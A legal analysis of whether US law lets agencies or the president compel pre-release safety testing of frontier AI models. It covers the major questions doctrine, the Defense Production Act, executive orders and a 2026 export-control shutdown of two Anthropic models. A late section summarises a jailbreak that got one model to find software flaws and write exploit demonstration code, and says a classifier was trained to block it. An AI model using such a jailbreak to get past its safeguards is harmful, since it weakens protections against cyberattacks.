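The leading early case, *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), was about cigarettes. In 1996 the FDA had announced that nicotine was a "drug" and that cigarettes were "devices" for delivering it, and had issued rules to restrict their sale and marketing to minors. The Supreme Court ruled against the agency by five votes to four. The FDA had said for decades that it had no authority over tobacco, and Congress had meanwhile passed six laws on smoking and health. The FDA's statute also bars unsafe drugs and devices from the market, so the majority thought the agency would have had to ban cigarettes altogether. The majority did not believe that Congress would delegate so large a power "in so cryptic a fashion."

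Courts still applied Chevron deference then, and the FDA had a plausible argument that the words "drug" and "device" covered its rules. The case showed that an agency could lose that deference by claiming too much authority.

Congress gave the FDA power over tobacco nine years later, in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009. The act covers cigarettes and smokeless tobacco by name and lets the FDA extend its authority to other tobacco products by regulation, as the agency did for e-cigarettes in 2016. A company must generally get the FDA's permission before selling a new tobacco product. The act also prohibits the FDA from banning all cigarettes or requiring their nicotine to be cut to zero.

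The 2009 law has held up well in court. Makers of flavored e-liquids sued over the FDA's refusal to let them sell their products, and the main dispute at the Supreme Court in 2025 was whether the agency had unfairly changed its standards. The justices unanimously ruled for the FDA on that point and did not question its power to keep new tobacco products off the market.

This history closely parallels AI testing. In 1996 the FDA had scientific expertise, a serious public health problem to address and general statutory language in its favor, but it still needed Congress to pass a law about tobacco.

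### What made the later cases major

The main precedents are *West Virginia* and *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Supreme Court's student loan case. The table compares them with the earlier pandemic cases and the later tariff case, and the government lost all five.

| Case | Words the government relied on | Power it claimed | Scale the Court cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eviction moratorium (2021) | measures "necessary to prevent" the spread of disease | Stop evictions nationwide | Nearly $50 billion |
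| *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022) | "safe and healthful working conditions" | Require vaccination or weekly testing of workers | 84 million people |
| *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) | "best system of emission reduction" | Shift electricity generation away from coal | Coal's share falling from 38% to 27%; billions of dollars in costs |
| *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) | "waive or modify" | Cancel student debt | $430 billion; 43 million borrowers |
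| *Learning Resources* (2026) | "regulate … importation" | Impose tariffs of any size on any country | A projected $4 trillion off the deficit |

The Court considered more than size in these cases. Before the rule at issue in *West Virginia*, the EPA had for more than four decades set limits that a power plant could meet by running more cleanly. Its 2015 Clean Power Plan set limits that no coal plant could meet with its own equipment, so owners would have had to run their plants less or pay for cleaner generation elsewhere. The majority said the EPA had claimed this power under a little-used "backwater" of the Clean Air Act. It also noted that the EPA, in a funding request, had admitted needing expertise it did not traditionally use, and that Congress had repeatedly rejected similar schemes for trading carbon emissions.

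The majority also reasoned that if the EPA could decide how much coal power was best for the country, it could perhaps force coal plants to stop generating altogether. The government replied that the statute required the EPA to consider cost and the reliability of the grid. Chief Justice John Roberts thought this made matters worse, because the EPA alone would then weigh the country's energy policy.

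In the student loan case, the Court interpreted a 2003 law that lets the Secretary of Education "waive or modify" loan rules in a national emergency. Earlier secretaries had used it for small changes, such as letting students ask for a leave of absence without a written request. The Biden administration used it for a plan to forgive up to $20,000 per borrower, which would have cost nearly a third of the government's annual discretionary spending. Roberts wrote that to "modify" means to make modest changes, and that Congress had considered more than 80 student loan bills in a single two-year session without adopting such a program.

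The government would have lost *Biden v. Nebraska* even without the major questions doctrine. Davis Polk's *Biden v. Nebraska and the major questions doctrine* quotes the majority as finding no authority for the plan "even when examined using the ordinary tools of statutory interpretation." Courts often rely on both the doctrine and ordinary interpretation, and a court ruling on the hypothetical testing rule might well do the same.

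Agencies sometimes win. In January 2022, on the day it blocked the OSHA rule, the Court allowed a vaccine requirement covering millions of health care workers in *Biden v. Missouri*. The statute did not mention vaccines, but it let the health department set safety conditions for facilities that take federal money. The department already imposed many such conditions, and states commonly required vaccinations for health care workers. So an agency can exercise a major power under general words if the power resembles what the agency already does.

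### Nine justices and a tariff

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets a president who has declared a national emergency over a threat from abroad "regulate … importation" of foreign property. In 2025 President Trump used it to put tariffs of 25 percent on most Canadian and Mexican goods and at least 10 percent on imports from all trading partners. The tariffs raised more than $200 billion, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026).

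The Supreme Court held 6–3 on February 20, 2026, that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The six justices in the majority agreed that a power to regulate does not ordinarily include a power to tax. The government could not name another statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. When Congress has let presidents set tariffs, it has used words like "duty" and usually capped the rate or the duration.

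The six justices disagreed about whether the major questions doctrine was needed. Only Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett relied on it. Justices Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. Kagan pointed out that the key provision combines nine verbs with 11 kinds of transaction, which makes 99 possible actions, and that apart from the one in dispute, none of them raises revenue.

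Kavanaugh, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, agreed that the tariffs were major but thought Congress had clearly authorized them. President Nixon had imposed a 10 percent tariff in 1971, and a court had upheld it under an older law. Two years after that ruling, Congress repeated the wording the court had relied on in IEEPA. The law firm Hunton noted in its *Special Analysis* that, with seven separate opinions, no view of the doctrine won a majority.

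The government had also asked for two exceptions, one of them for emergency statutes, which it said Congress writes broadly on purpose. Roberts answered that a majority had already rejected this argument in the student loan case. He added that emergencies tend to last. The first one declared under IEEPA, over the Iranian hostage crisis, is still in force after more than four decades.

The other exception was for foreign affairs, where the law is less clear. Roberts wrote that this exception made little sense for tariffs, because the Constitution gives Congress alone the power to impose them in peacetime. He left open whether it might apply to other powers that affect foreign relations. Gorsuch accepted that the doctrine may have less force where the president shares constitutional authority with Congress, as with the armed forces. Kavanaugh would have exempted foreign affairs statutes in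 general. He counted six justices who would not apply the doctrine to those statutes: the three dissenters and the three who do not accept the doctrine at all.

### A special rule, or just careful reading?

Kagan has been the doctrine's main critic on the Court. She thinks judges should read a delegation in light of the whole statute, with some common sense about what Congress usually delegates, and go no further. In her view, the majority has used the doctrine to cancel broad powers that Congress meant to give. When the majority struck down the loan plan in *Biden v. Nebraska*, Kagan (2023) wrote that the Court had exceeded its "proper, limited role."

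Gorsuch defends the doctrine because it protects Congress's constitutional power to make laws. If a court wrongly finds a large power in vague words, Congress may struggle to take it back, since the president can veto the repeal. He also accused Kagan of inconsistency for reading the pandemic and climate statutes broadly and the tariff statute narrowly. She replied that the same method gives different results because Congress writes different statutes. Her answer is fair, though the tariff case shows that ordinary statutory interpretation can be almost as demanding as the doctrine when a claimed power is unusual enough.

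Barrett's position is between theirs. She sees the doctrine as a description of how people normally understand instructions. *Justice Barrett's Concurrence in Biden V Nebraska* (Duncan, 2023) singles out her babysitter example for praise. A parent leaves young children with a babysitter for the weekend, hands over a credit card and says to make sure the kids have fun. The babysitter takes them to an out-of-town amusement park and a hotel. The parent's words arguably cover the trip, but most people would expect a parent who had this in mind to be more explicit. Other facts, such as park tickets left on the kitchen counter, could show that the parent had allowed it.

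Barrett treats the Constitution as part of this context, because a reader who knows that Congress makes the laws will expect it to make the biggest decisions itself. But she is wary of rejecting the most natural reading of a statute just to make Congress speak more precisely. Gorsuch finds her approach unclear and thinks the cases already require a clear statement, even if Barrett doesn't call it that.

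The disagreement between Barrett and Gorsuch could matter for an AI statute. Suppose Congress did not explicitly require developers to wait for approval, but created a testing office, set deadlines for its decisions and fixed a penalty for releasing a model early. Barrett could treat these provisions as evidence that Congress meant to require approval. Gorsuch might want more, though he does not insist on particular words. He said that "tax on imported goods" would have worked as well as "tariff" in IEEPA.

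The other common criticism is that the threshold for a "major" question is unclear. The Cato Institute's *West Virginia v. EPA: Some Answers about Major Questions* faults Roberts for giving lower courts little guidance. The Daily Signal's *Conservative Justices Wrestle With Distinction Between Presidential and Bureaucratic Authority* calls the lines between major and minor questions "hardly crystalline," and points out that national policies are seldom small or cheap. Roberts argued in *West Virginia* that the cases form an identifiable body of law about one recurring problem.

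The tariff case supports the critics, because a company's lawyer could not have predicted the result from the list of four considerations. Gorsuch and Kavanaugh applied the same list to the same statute, and Gorsuch found that three considerations counted against the president while Kavanaugh found that none did. They disagreed about how much a single tariff in 1971 proved.

### The hypothetical rule as a major question

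Even if a generous judge accepted NIST's reading of its charter as plausible, the doctrine would still require the judge to decide whether NIST was claiming a major power with the hypothetical rule.

The companies would first point to the size of the industry. AI developers and their cloud suppliers spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly on data centers and chips, and much of that spending depends on being able to sell new models. The Court has previously asked whether an agency was claiming control over "a significant portion of the American economy," and a power to decide when the leading AI models may go on sale would fit that description.

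The government would answer that the Court should count the cost of the rule, which would be much smaller than the size of the industry. If, for illustration, the rule covered ten releases a year and each would earn $20 billion in its first year, a 30-day wait would hold back about $1.6 billion per release, or $16 billion in total. The companies would recover some of it later. That total is about a third of the figure in the eviction case, but still in the "billions" that the Court mentioned in *West Virginia*. It would rise quickly if NIST's testers ran late.

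A court would probably also consider what else NIST could do on the same legal theory. If "all actions necessary and appropriate" covers a 30-day wait for models above 10^26 operations, it could also cover a year's wait for much smaller ones. Roberts raised this kind of concern about the EPA, and the government would have a weaker reply under NIST's charter. The Clean Air Act at least required the EPA to consider cost and energy needs, while NIST's statutes contain no standard for deciding which AI models are safe enough to release.

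The rule would also be new. NIST has never required a private company to submit software for testing, let alone kept software off the market, and it has always described its AI work as voluntary. The Court gave weight to similar histories at OSHA and the FDA. The government could respond that NIST's AI provisions date only from 2021, so the agency has not left a power unused for half a century. But the government would most need the language in the charter and the rulemaking clause, which is much older.

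Members of Congress have repeatedly debated compulsory testing without passing a law. The companies would compare this with the failed carbon trading and student loan bills. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since bills can fail for many reasons, including lack of time and disagreement over the details of a policy that most members support. Still, the Court has used such failures against agencies several times and would have little reason to ignore them here.

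The government's best domestic argument is that the rule would affect only a few companies. Few developers can afford to train models of this size, whereas OSHA's rule covered 84 million people. But the Clean Power Plan also applied directly to one industry, and the Court looked at its effects on everyone who used electricity. Many businesses build their products on other companies' AI models, so a delay would affect them too.

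The government could also argue that it was only requiring a test. OSHA made a similar argument for its vaccine rule, which let workers take weekly tests instead, and lost. A NIST test would be easier to defend if the developer could release the model on schedule whatever the result. In *West Virginia*, Roberts distinguished between a rule that incidentally causes coal plants to lose some business and one that sets their market share. A testing duty that slightly slowed a release would be closer to the first. The hypothetical rule is harder to defend because it requires developers to delay release.

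### Does national security take the rule outside the doctrine?

The institute tests models for dangers such as helping with cyberattacks, so the government would probably argue that the rule protects national security. The best support for this argument is Justice Kavanaugh's solo concurrence in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, a 2025 Supreme Court case about telephone subsidies. He wrote that the Court had not applied the major questions doctrine to national security or foreign policy.

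His first reason was that threats change quickly, so Congress usually means to give the president flexibility in these areas and says so when it wants to set limits. His second was that the president has some constitutional power of his own to act there without Congress. In the tariff case he cited the 1981 decision *Dames & Moore v. Regan*. The Court there let President Reagan suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran, as part of the settlement that freed the hostages, without requiring clear authorization from Congress. Gorsuch answered that the decision rested partly on the president's independent power to make agreements with other countries.

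The argument is weaker for NIST, which would be acting under a law about measurement and research, than for an agency with a security statute. In defending the tariffs, Kavanaugh stressed that IEEPA expressly concerns foreign threats and that the tariffs did not apply to goods made in America. The hypothetical rule would make American companies submit products for testing before selling them to American customers, and Kavanaugh wrote in *Consumers' Research* that the doctrine applies "in the domestic sphere."

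Such an exception would also be hard to limit. Gorsuch asked whether the climate and pandemic cases had been foreign affairs cases too, since both problems crossed borders. Almost any powerful technology has military uses, so if a security purpose were enough, an agency could avoid the doctrine by describing its rule as a security measure. The exception would fit better if the government acted under a statute about foreign threats or trade, as it did in June 2026 when it restricted exports of two models made by the AI company Anthropic.

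NIST would probably not get five votes if the nine justices who decided the tariff case heard a challenge to the hypothetical rule. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett would probably find that the release gate raises a major question and that Congress has not clearly authorized it. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson would not use the doctrine, but Kagan's method would still defeat the rule, because a power to hold back a company's product would be as out of place among NIST's functions as a tax was among the 99 actions in IEEPA. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito are the most open to the security argument, but they would first have to find that NIST's statute covers compulsory testing.

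The Regulatory Review wrote after the tariff decision that the major questions doctrine appears "more tenuous." Even if the Court abandoned the doctrine, NIST would still need a new statute to make AI testing compulsory.

### A duty to report

Suppose NIST instead required developers only to report when they were training a model using more than 10^26 operations, and to submit the results of their own safety tests. They could still release the model whenever they liked. Complying would mostly take staff time, although companies would worry about leaks. Federal agencies routinely collect information from businesses, so it would be hard to call this requirement a transformation of the industry.

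A compulsory testing rule would probably not count as a major question, but NIST would still lack the statutory authority to issue it. Whether the rule is major would matter if the government relied on a statute that already lets it demand information from companies, such as the one President Biden used for his 2023 reporting order. Under such a statute, a court would probably ask only the ordinary *Loper Bright* question, and the government would have a fair chance of winning.

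A reporting duty could become a major question if it covered enough people and organizations. In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), the Court rejected a reading of the Clean Air Act that would have required millions of small sources, including hotels and office buildings, to get permits. An AI reporting rule with a very low threshold could raise a similar objection, since it might cover universities, small companies and hobbyists who adapt existing models.

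The government also could not turn a power to collect reports into a power to block releases. In the student loan case, the Secretary of Education relied partly on a provision telling him to publish the terms that would replace any rules he waived. Roberts called it "a humdrum reporting requirement" and held that it gave the Secretary no power to write new loan terms. If Congress passed a law that only made developers report their test results, courts would likewise not let an agency use it to hold back a dangerous model.

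## Could a president make testing compulsory by executive order?

A president could probably use an executive order to make AI companies report the results of their own safety tests, as President Biden did in 2023. Keeping a model off the market until the government had tested it would take much more legal power, which no existing statute outside export control law appears to give a president.

An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch. Officials must follow it because they work for the president. A private company must follow it only if a statute or the Constitution gives the president, or the agency carrying out the order, power over that company. A president could therefore tell NIST to issue the hypothetical rule, but the order would not give NIST any powers beyond those in its statutes.

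### Truman and the steel mills

The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Steelworkers were about to strike during the Korean War, and President Truman feared that the army would run short of weapons. He ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them six to three.

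Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power to issue the order "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself," and he found it in neither. Two statutes let the president take private property under certain conditions, including the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Biden later used for AI. The government admitted that it had not met those conditions and complained that the Act's procedure was too "cumbersome" for the crisis. In 1947 Congress had also considered and rejected letting the government seize plants to prevent strikes.

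Courts now rely mostly on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which sorts presidential actions into three categories:

1. If Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its greatest.
2. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president must rely on his own constitutional powers. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight," where the result may depend on events and on how Congress has behaved.
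3. If the action conflicts with what Congress wants, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb." He wins only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, dissenting, thought a president must be able to preserve the status quo in an emergency until Congress can act. Truman had reported the seizure to Congress at once and promised to accept its decision. A president who feared that a new AI model was about to cause a disaster could make the same argument, but it failed in 1952, during a war in which the army plainly needed steel.

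The government would probably put a compulsory testing order in the second category, since Congress has never forbidden such testing. Companies would argue for the third, pointing out that Congress chose the word "voluntary" for NIST's AI framework. The government's view seems more accurate, because making one agency's framework voluntary does not ban all compulsory testing. Even so, the president would need a statute, because the Constitution gives the power to regulate commerce to Congress. Without one, he would have to rely on his military and foreign affairs powers, which let him decide how the armed forces test the AI they use but do not obviously reach a chatbot that an American company sells to American customers. Jackson warned against treating the president as "Commander-in-Chief of the country, its industries and its inhabitants."

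### Biden's reporting order

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023, is the closest any president has come to compulsory testing. It told the Secretary of Commerce to require three kinds of information from companies that were developing, or planned to develop, very large models:

- their training plans, and how they would protect the training from attack;
- who held the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and how the holders kept them secure;
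- the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do something harmful, and what the company had done in response.

Until the department chose its own threshold, the order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure that the hypothetical rule borrows. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second also had to report. Running constantly at that speed, a cluster would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations.

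The legal basis was the information-gathering section of the Defense Production Act, 50 U.S.C. 4555. It lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise." He may require reports, inspect records, premises and property, and take sworn testimony. Anyone who willfully refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. If a company asks the government to keep its information confidential, the government must do so unless the president finds that secrecy would harm the national defense.

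The section also limits the power to information "necessary or appropriate" to administering or enforcing the Act, which includes studying whether American industry can support the national defense. Officials must first define the scope and purpose of an inquiry and make sure that no federal agency or other responsible body already has adequate data.

The Commerce Department began collecting reports in early 2024. That September its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which handles export controls and surveys defense-related industries, proposed a rule to make the reporting quarterly. A company would tell BIS if it was training a model above the threshold or planned to within six months, and would then have 30 days to answer questions from BIS. The bureau expected the rule to affect no more than about 15 companies.

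None of this required a company to let the government test anything. A developer could report that it had run no red-team tests, or report an alarming result and still release the model. The order directed NIST to write guidance on how to run red-team tests, but the institute's own testing still depended on agreements with the companies. Even when the White House wanted to go as far as existing law allowed, it made only the reporting compulsory, and it put BIS in charge of that.

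### Did the order stretch the Act?

Congress passed the Defense Production Act to get the government the tanks, steel and other supplies it needed for the Korean War. Title I lets the president make companies accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III lets him pay companies to expand production. Opponents of Biden's order, mainly Republicans and technology trade groups, argued that he had used a law about producing goods to supervise software. The Republican Party's 2024 platform promised to repeal the order.

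Criticism of the Act extends beyond its use for AI. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, argues that administrations of both parties have made the law a general-purpose tool for intervening in the economy, under an ever-expanding definition of national defense. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) lists vaccines, clean energy, minerals and natural gas among its recent uses. But Congress itself broadened the Act's definition of national defense, which now covers homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, and has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for work under the Act since 2020.

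A more precise objection is that section 4555 lets the government gather information to carry out the Act, but Biden was not using the reports to place orders with AI companies or to fund them. The government answered by citing the clause on industry studies, which BIS has long used to send companies mandatory surveys. In 2011, for example, it asked telecommunications companies about foreign-made equipment in their networks. The opponents could reply that a duty to report every quarter for as long as a company trains large models looks more like regulation than like a study, which comes to an end.

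Biden's order was easier to defend where it required companies to report their training and security than where it required them to report test results. The government can hardly judge whether the AI industry could support the military without knowing who is training the largest models and how well they guard them. Whether a model helps an amateur make a pathogen has more to do with public safety than with industrial capacity, although a model's skill at finding software flaws bears directly on critical infrastructure. A court could uphold the training and security requirements and strike down part of the requirement to report test results.

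The *Loper Bright* decision would not necessarily weaken the government's case, because section 4555 lets the president demand what is necessary or appropriate "in his discretion." President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before BIS had finished its rule, so no court ruled on the reporting duty.

### Whether the Act is still in force

The Defense Production Act is in force as of December 5, 2026, but is due to expire on December 11. Most of it has always had an expiry date, and Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 reauthorizations since 1950. The group notes that Congress let the power to requisition property, the one Truman had found too slow, expire in 1953.

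The Act lapsed in October 2025. Congress revived it that November, then extended it to January 30, 2026, and later to September 30. The latest extension is part of a stopgap funding law, as ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* explains. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the law passed the Senate 90–6 and the House 370–48. Trump signed it in early September. A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to 2031 and limit Title I's contract powers to declared emergencies and disasters. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a companion bill.

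It isn't clear whether the president would keep the reporting power if the Act lapsed. Section 4555 grants that power while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter." But the Act's expiry clause exempts only a few sections, and *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) does not list 4555 among them. A company that received a questionnaire during a lapse would have a reasonable argument for not answering it. The effect on priority contracts is clearer, as the law firm Haynes Boone advised in 2025 that agencies could not issue new ones until Congress renewed the Act.

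### Trump's order of June 2026

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, after months in which new models had proved alarmingly good at finding security flaws. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) described it as a fundamental change from the administration's hands-off approach. The article also called Biden's approach voluntary, but although testing was voluntary under Biden's order, reporting was mandatory. Trump's order is weaker than the Biden order he revoked in that it does not require AI companies to do anything.

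*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) does not invoke the Defense Production Act. Trump issued the order under his general authority from "the Constitution and the laws of the United States," which was enough because the order instructed only his own officials. Section 3 gave the Departments of the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security 60 days to complete two tasks and told them to consult NIST and several other offices.

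The first task was to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, would use it to decide which models count as a "covered frontier model." The second task was to design a voluntary framework with the developers. A developer could ask whether a model in development was covered, and could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its early release to "trusted partners," such as operators of critical infrastructure. The government and the developer would choose these partners together, and the developer's trade secrets would be protected. The order set no penalty for developers that declined. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the voluntary framework could leave gaps if major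 developers stayed out.

Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. This stops officials from citing section 3 as their authority for a licensing scheme, but it does not forbid them to use a power they hold under another law. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) therefore goes a little too far in saying that section 3(c) explicitly forbids an approach like the FDA's. Another clause of the order preserves powers held under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one that same month when it took two Anthropic models offline under export control law. Section 3(c) also does not mention compulsory reporting. A company could not sue to enforce section 3(c) in any case, because the order creates no legal rights against the government.

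### From an "FDA for AI" to 30 days

Some administration officials had seemed to want stronger oversight. Lennett reports that before the first draft appeared in May, they publicly compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI," which suggests that a company would need the government's permission before selling a model, as a drug company does before selling a new drug. Neither version of Trump's order claimed that power, and both contained the same language against mandatory licensing.

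Trump called off the signing of the May draft after the White House had already invited AI executives to the Oval Office for it. Lennett describes an overnight campaign against the draft by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as something only "doomers" wanted. Trump said he did not want a "blocker" on America's lead over China. Politico published a leaked draft on May 22, and Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the order Trump signed 11 days later nearly identical to it. The main known difference is the length of the government's access, which the May draft set at up to 90 days.

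The companies' alarm over a voluntary scheme makes sense if they doubted it would stay voluntary. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, spoke of a "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" in the final order. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the order would do almost nothing to protect Americans because it was voluntary. The order's text better supports Sanders, though Thierer was talking about how officials might use it.

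### The framework nobody has published

The administration finished the framework roughly on time. A White House official confirmed on August 3 that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Company representatives went to Washington the next day to review it. The White House planned to show it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

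Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports some of the framework's leaked contents. According to people briefed on the meetings, it covers closed-source models, whose developers do not publish the weights, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models and adds that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. Nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so a compulsory scheme would probably need to treat open models differently.

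The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers, who may read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In the title, Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. No official version appears to have been published since.

The secrecy would matter in court if the government tried to enforce the framework. The Freedom of Information Act requires agencies to publish generally applicable rules in the Federal Register, and an agency cannot hold an unpublished rule against someone who had no actual notice of it. The companies at the August meeting had notice, but a startup that was not invited could argue that it had no way of knowing what the government expected.

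### What a future president could do

A future president could revive the 2023 approach quickly, as long as the Defense Production Act was in force. Once the president signed a new order, the Commerce Department could send companies questionnaires without first issuing a rule. The order could require more detail than Biden's did, including the methods behind each test and any dangerous results the company had decided not to act on. A duty to report would probably not trigger the major questions doctrine. The order would give the government a legal right to information that it now gets only from companies that agree to share it.

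The president might also try to use section 4555 to require the tests themselves. It allows inspection of a company's "property," and a government lawyer could argue that a model is property and that testing it is inspecting it. If the tests measured something relevant to defense, such as how well the model could attack a power grid, they might count as part of an industry study. Of the statutes discussed so far, this one offers the strongest basis for compulsory testing, and it is a serious challenge to the idea that any such testing would need new legislation.

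One weakness in the argument is that Congress put "property" in a list with books, records and premises, which suggests a power to look at what a company has, rather than to run experiments on it for weeks. The Fourth Amendment would also limit the government. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal workplace safety inspectors generally needed a warrant to search a business whose owner objected. A judge might approve a narrow inspection of one model for a stated defense purpose, but would be much less likely to approve routine testing of every new frontier model. The developer could also release the model during the inspection, because section 4555 contains no power to stop a sale, so the hypothetical rule would still lose its waiting period. Finally, the power would belong to the president and whichever agency he chose, so NIST might run the tests without becoming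 a regulator in its own right.

Title I is a less promising route. The government could try ordering a developer to accept a contract for early access to a model and to fill it before other customers' orders. But the Commerce Department's rules let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, which arguably includes an unreleased model. Even if the company had to accept, the contract would give the government a copy of the model but would not stop the company from releasing it to others.

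A president has more freedom over what the government buys. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies not to use AI models with ideological biases, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). A similar order could make government testing a condition of selling AI to federal agencies, but a developer could avoid the tests by giving up those sales.

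### How easily a successor could undo it

Biden's order lasted less than 15 months. Trump revoked it, together with dozens of other Biden orders, and did not have to consult Congress or justify the decision to a court. Any order that revived it would be just as easy to revoke.

A final rule would last somewhat longer. If BIS had finished the one it proposed in September 2024, the Trump administration could not have erased it by revoking Biden's order. BIS would normally have had to propose a repeal, consider public comments and give reasons that a court could review. Congress could have acted faster if BIS had finished the rule in Biden's last months, because the Congressional Review Act lets it cancel recent rules by simple majorities with the president's signature. BIS could not then have issued a similar rule without a new statute, so finishing late could have left a future president worse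 off than not finishing at all.

A successor could also keep the rule but make little use of it. Under the 2024 proposal, companies would have had to notify BIS of their training plans, but they would have supplied test results in answer to questions from BIS, and a new administration could have stopped asking them.

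## Did export control law already give the government a veto over AI models?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used a 2018 law to place an export restriction on two frontier models, which took both off the market. The restriction covered only foreigners, but Americans also lost access because the developer, Anthropic, could not tell which of its users were foreign. This episode is the strongest evidence that the government can already block a frontier model without a new statute. But the legal basis was uncertain, and the powers belong to the department's export bureau, not to NIST.

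### From the letter to the return of the models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who used it to defend computer systems.

Three days later Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such a letter requires one company to get a license for a named export, effective at once and without a public rulemaking. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic until further notice to apply for a license before exporting either model to "any destination worldwide" or transferring it to any foreign person anywhere, including foreigners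 living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Under the 2018 law, a willful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone. The directive even cut off Britain's AI Security Institute while it was testing them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

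Officials and company staff then negotiated almost daily, and on June 26 Lutnick sent another letter. Under its terms, Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to organizations named in an annex, to their foreign employees or to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time." The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). The letter did not ease the restrictions on Fable 5.

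The department lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, and the model returned the next day. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* records the June 30 action as the end of the whole directive. Anthropic said it was still working with the government on which other partners could have Mythos 5.

### Two accounts of one jailbreak

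Lutnick's first letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter did not explain why that risk had become unacceptable three days after the release.

Officials explained more through the press. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way of getting past the model's safeguards. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the concern to senior officials. David Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and the company refused. He said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export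 controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official blamed the company's attitude for the controls.

Anthropic described a much smaller problem. It said Amazon's technique got Fable 5 to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. When Anthropic ran the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The company still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests, and reported that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases.

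If Anthropic's comparison is right, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost nothing new. But Anthropic ran those tests itself while it was trying to get its product back, and the government does not appear to have published any of its own. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts sided with Anthropic in an open letter. They could vouch for how useful the models were to defenders, but that doesn't show whether the safeguards were adequate.

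### The two legal grounds

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main statute on exports of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* notes that the act has no expiration date, so it avoids the uncertainty surrounding the Defense Production Act. The U.S. Code's *Authority of the President* section directs the president to control the export of items under U.S. jurisdiction. BIS, the Commerce Department's export bureau, does this through the Export Administration Regulations.

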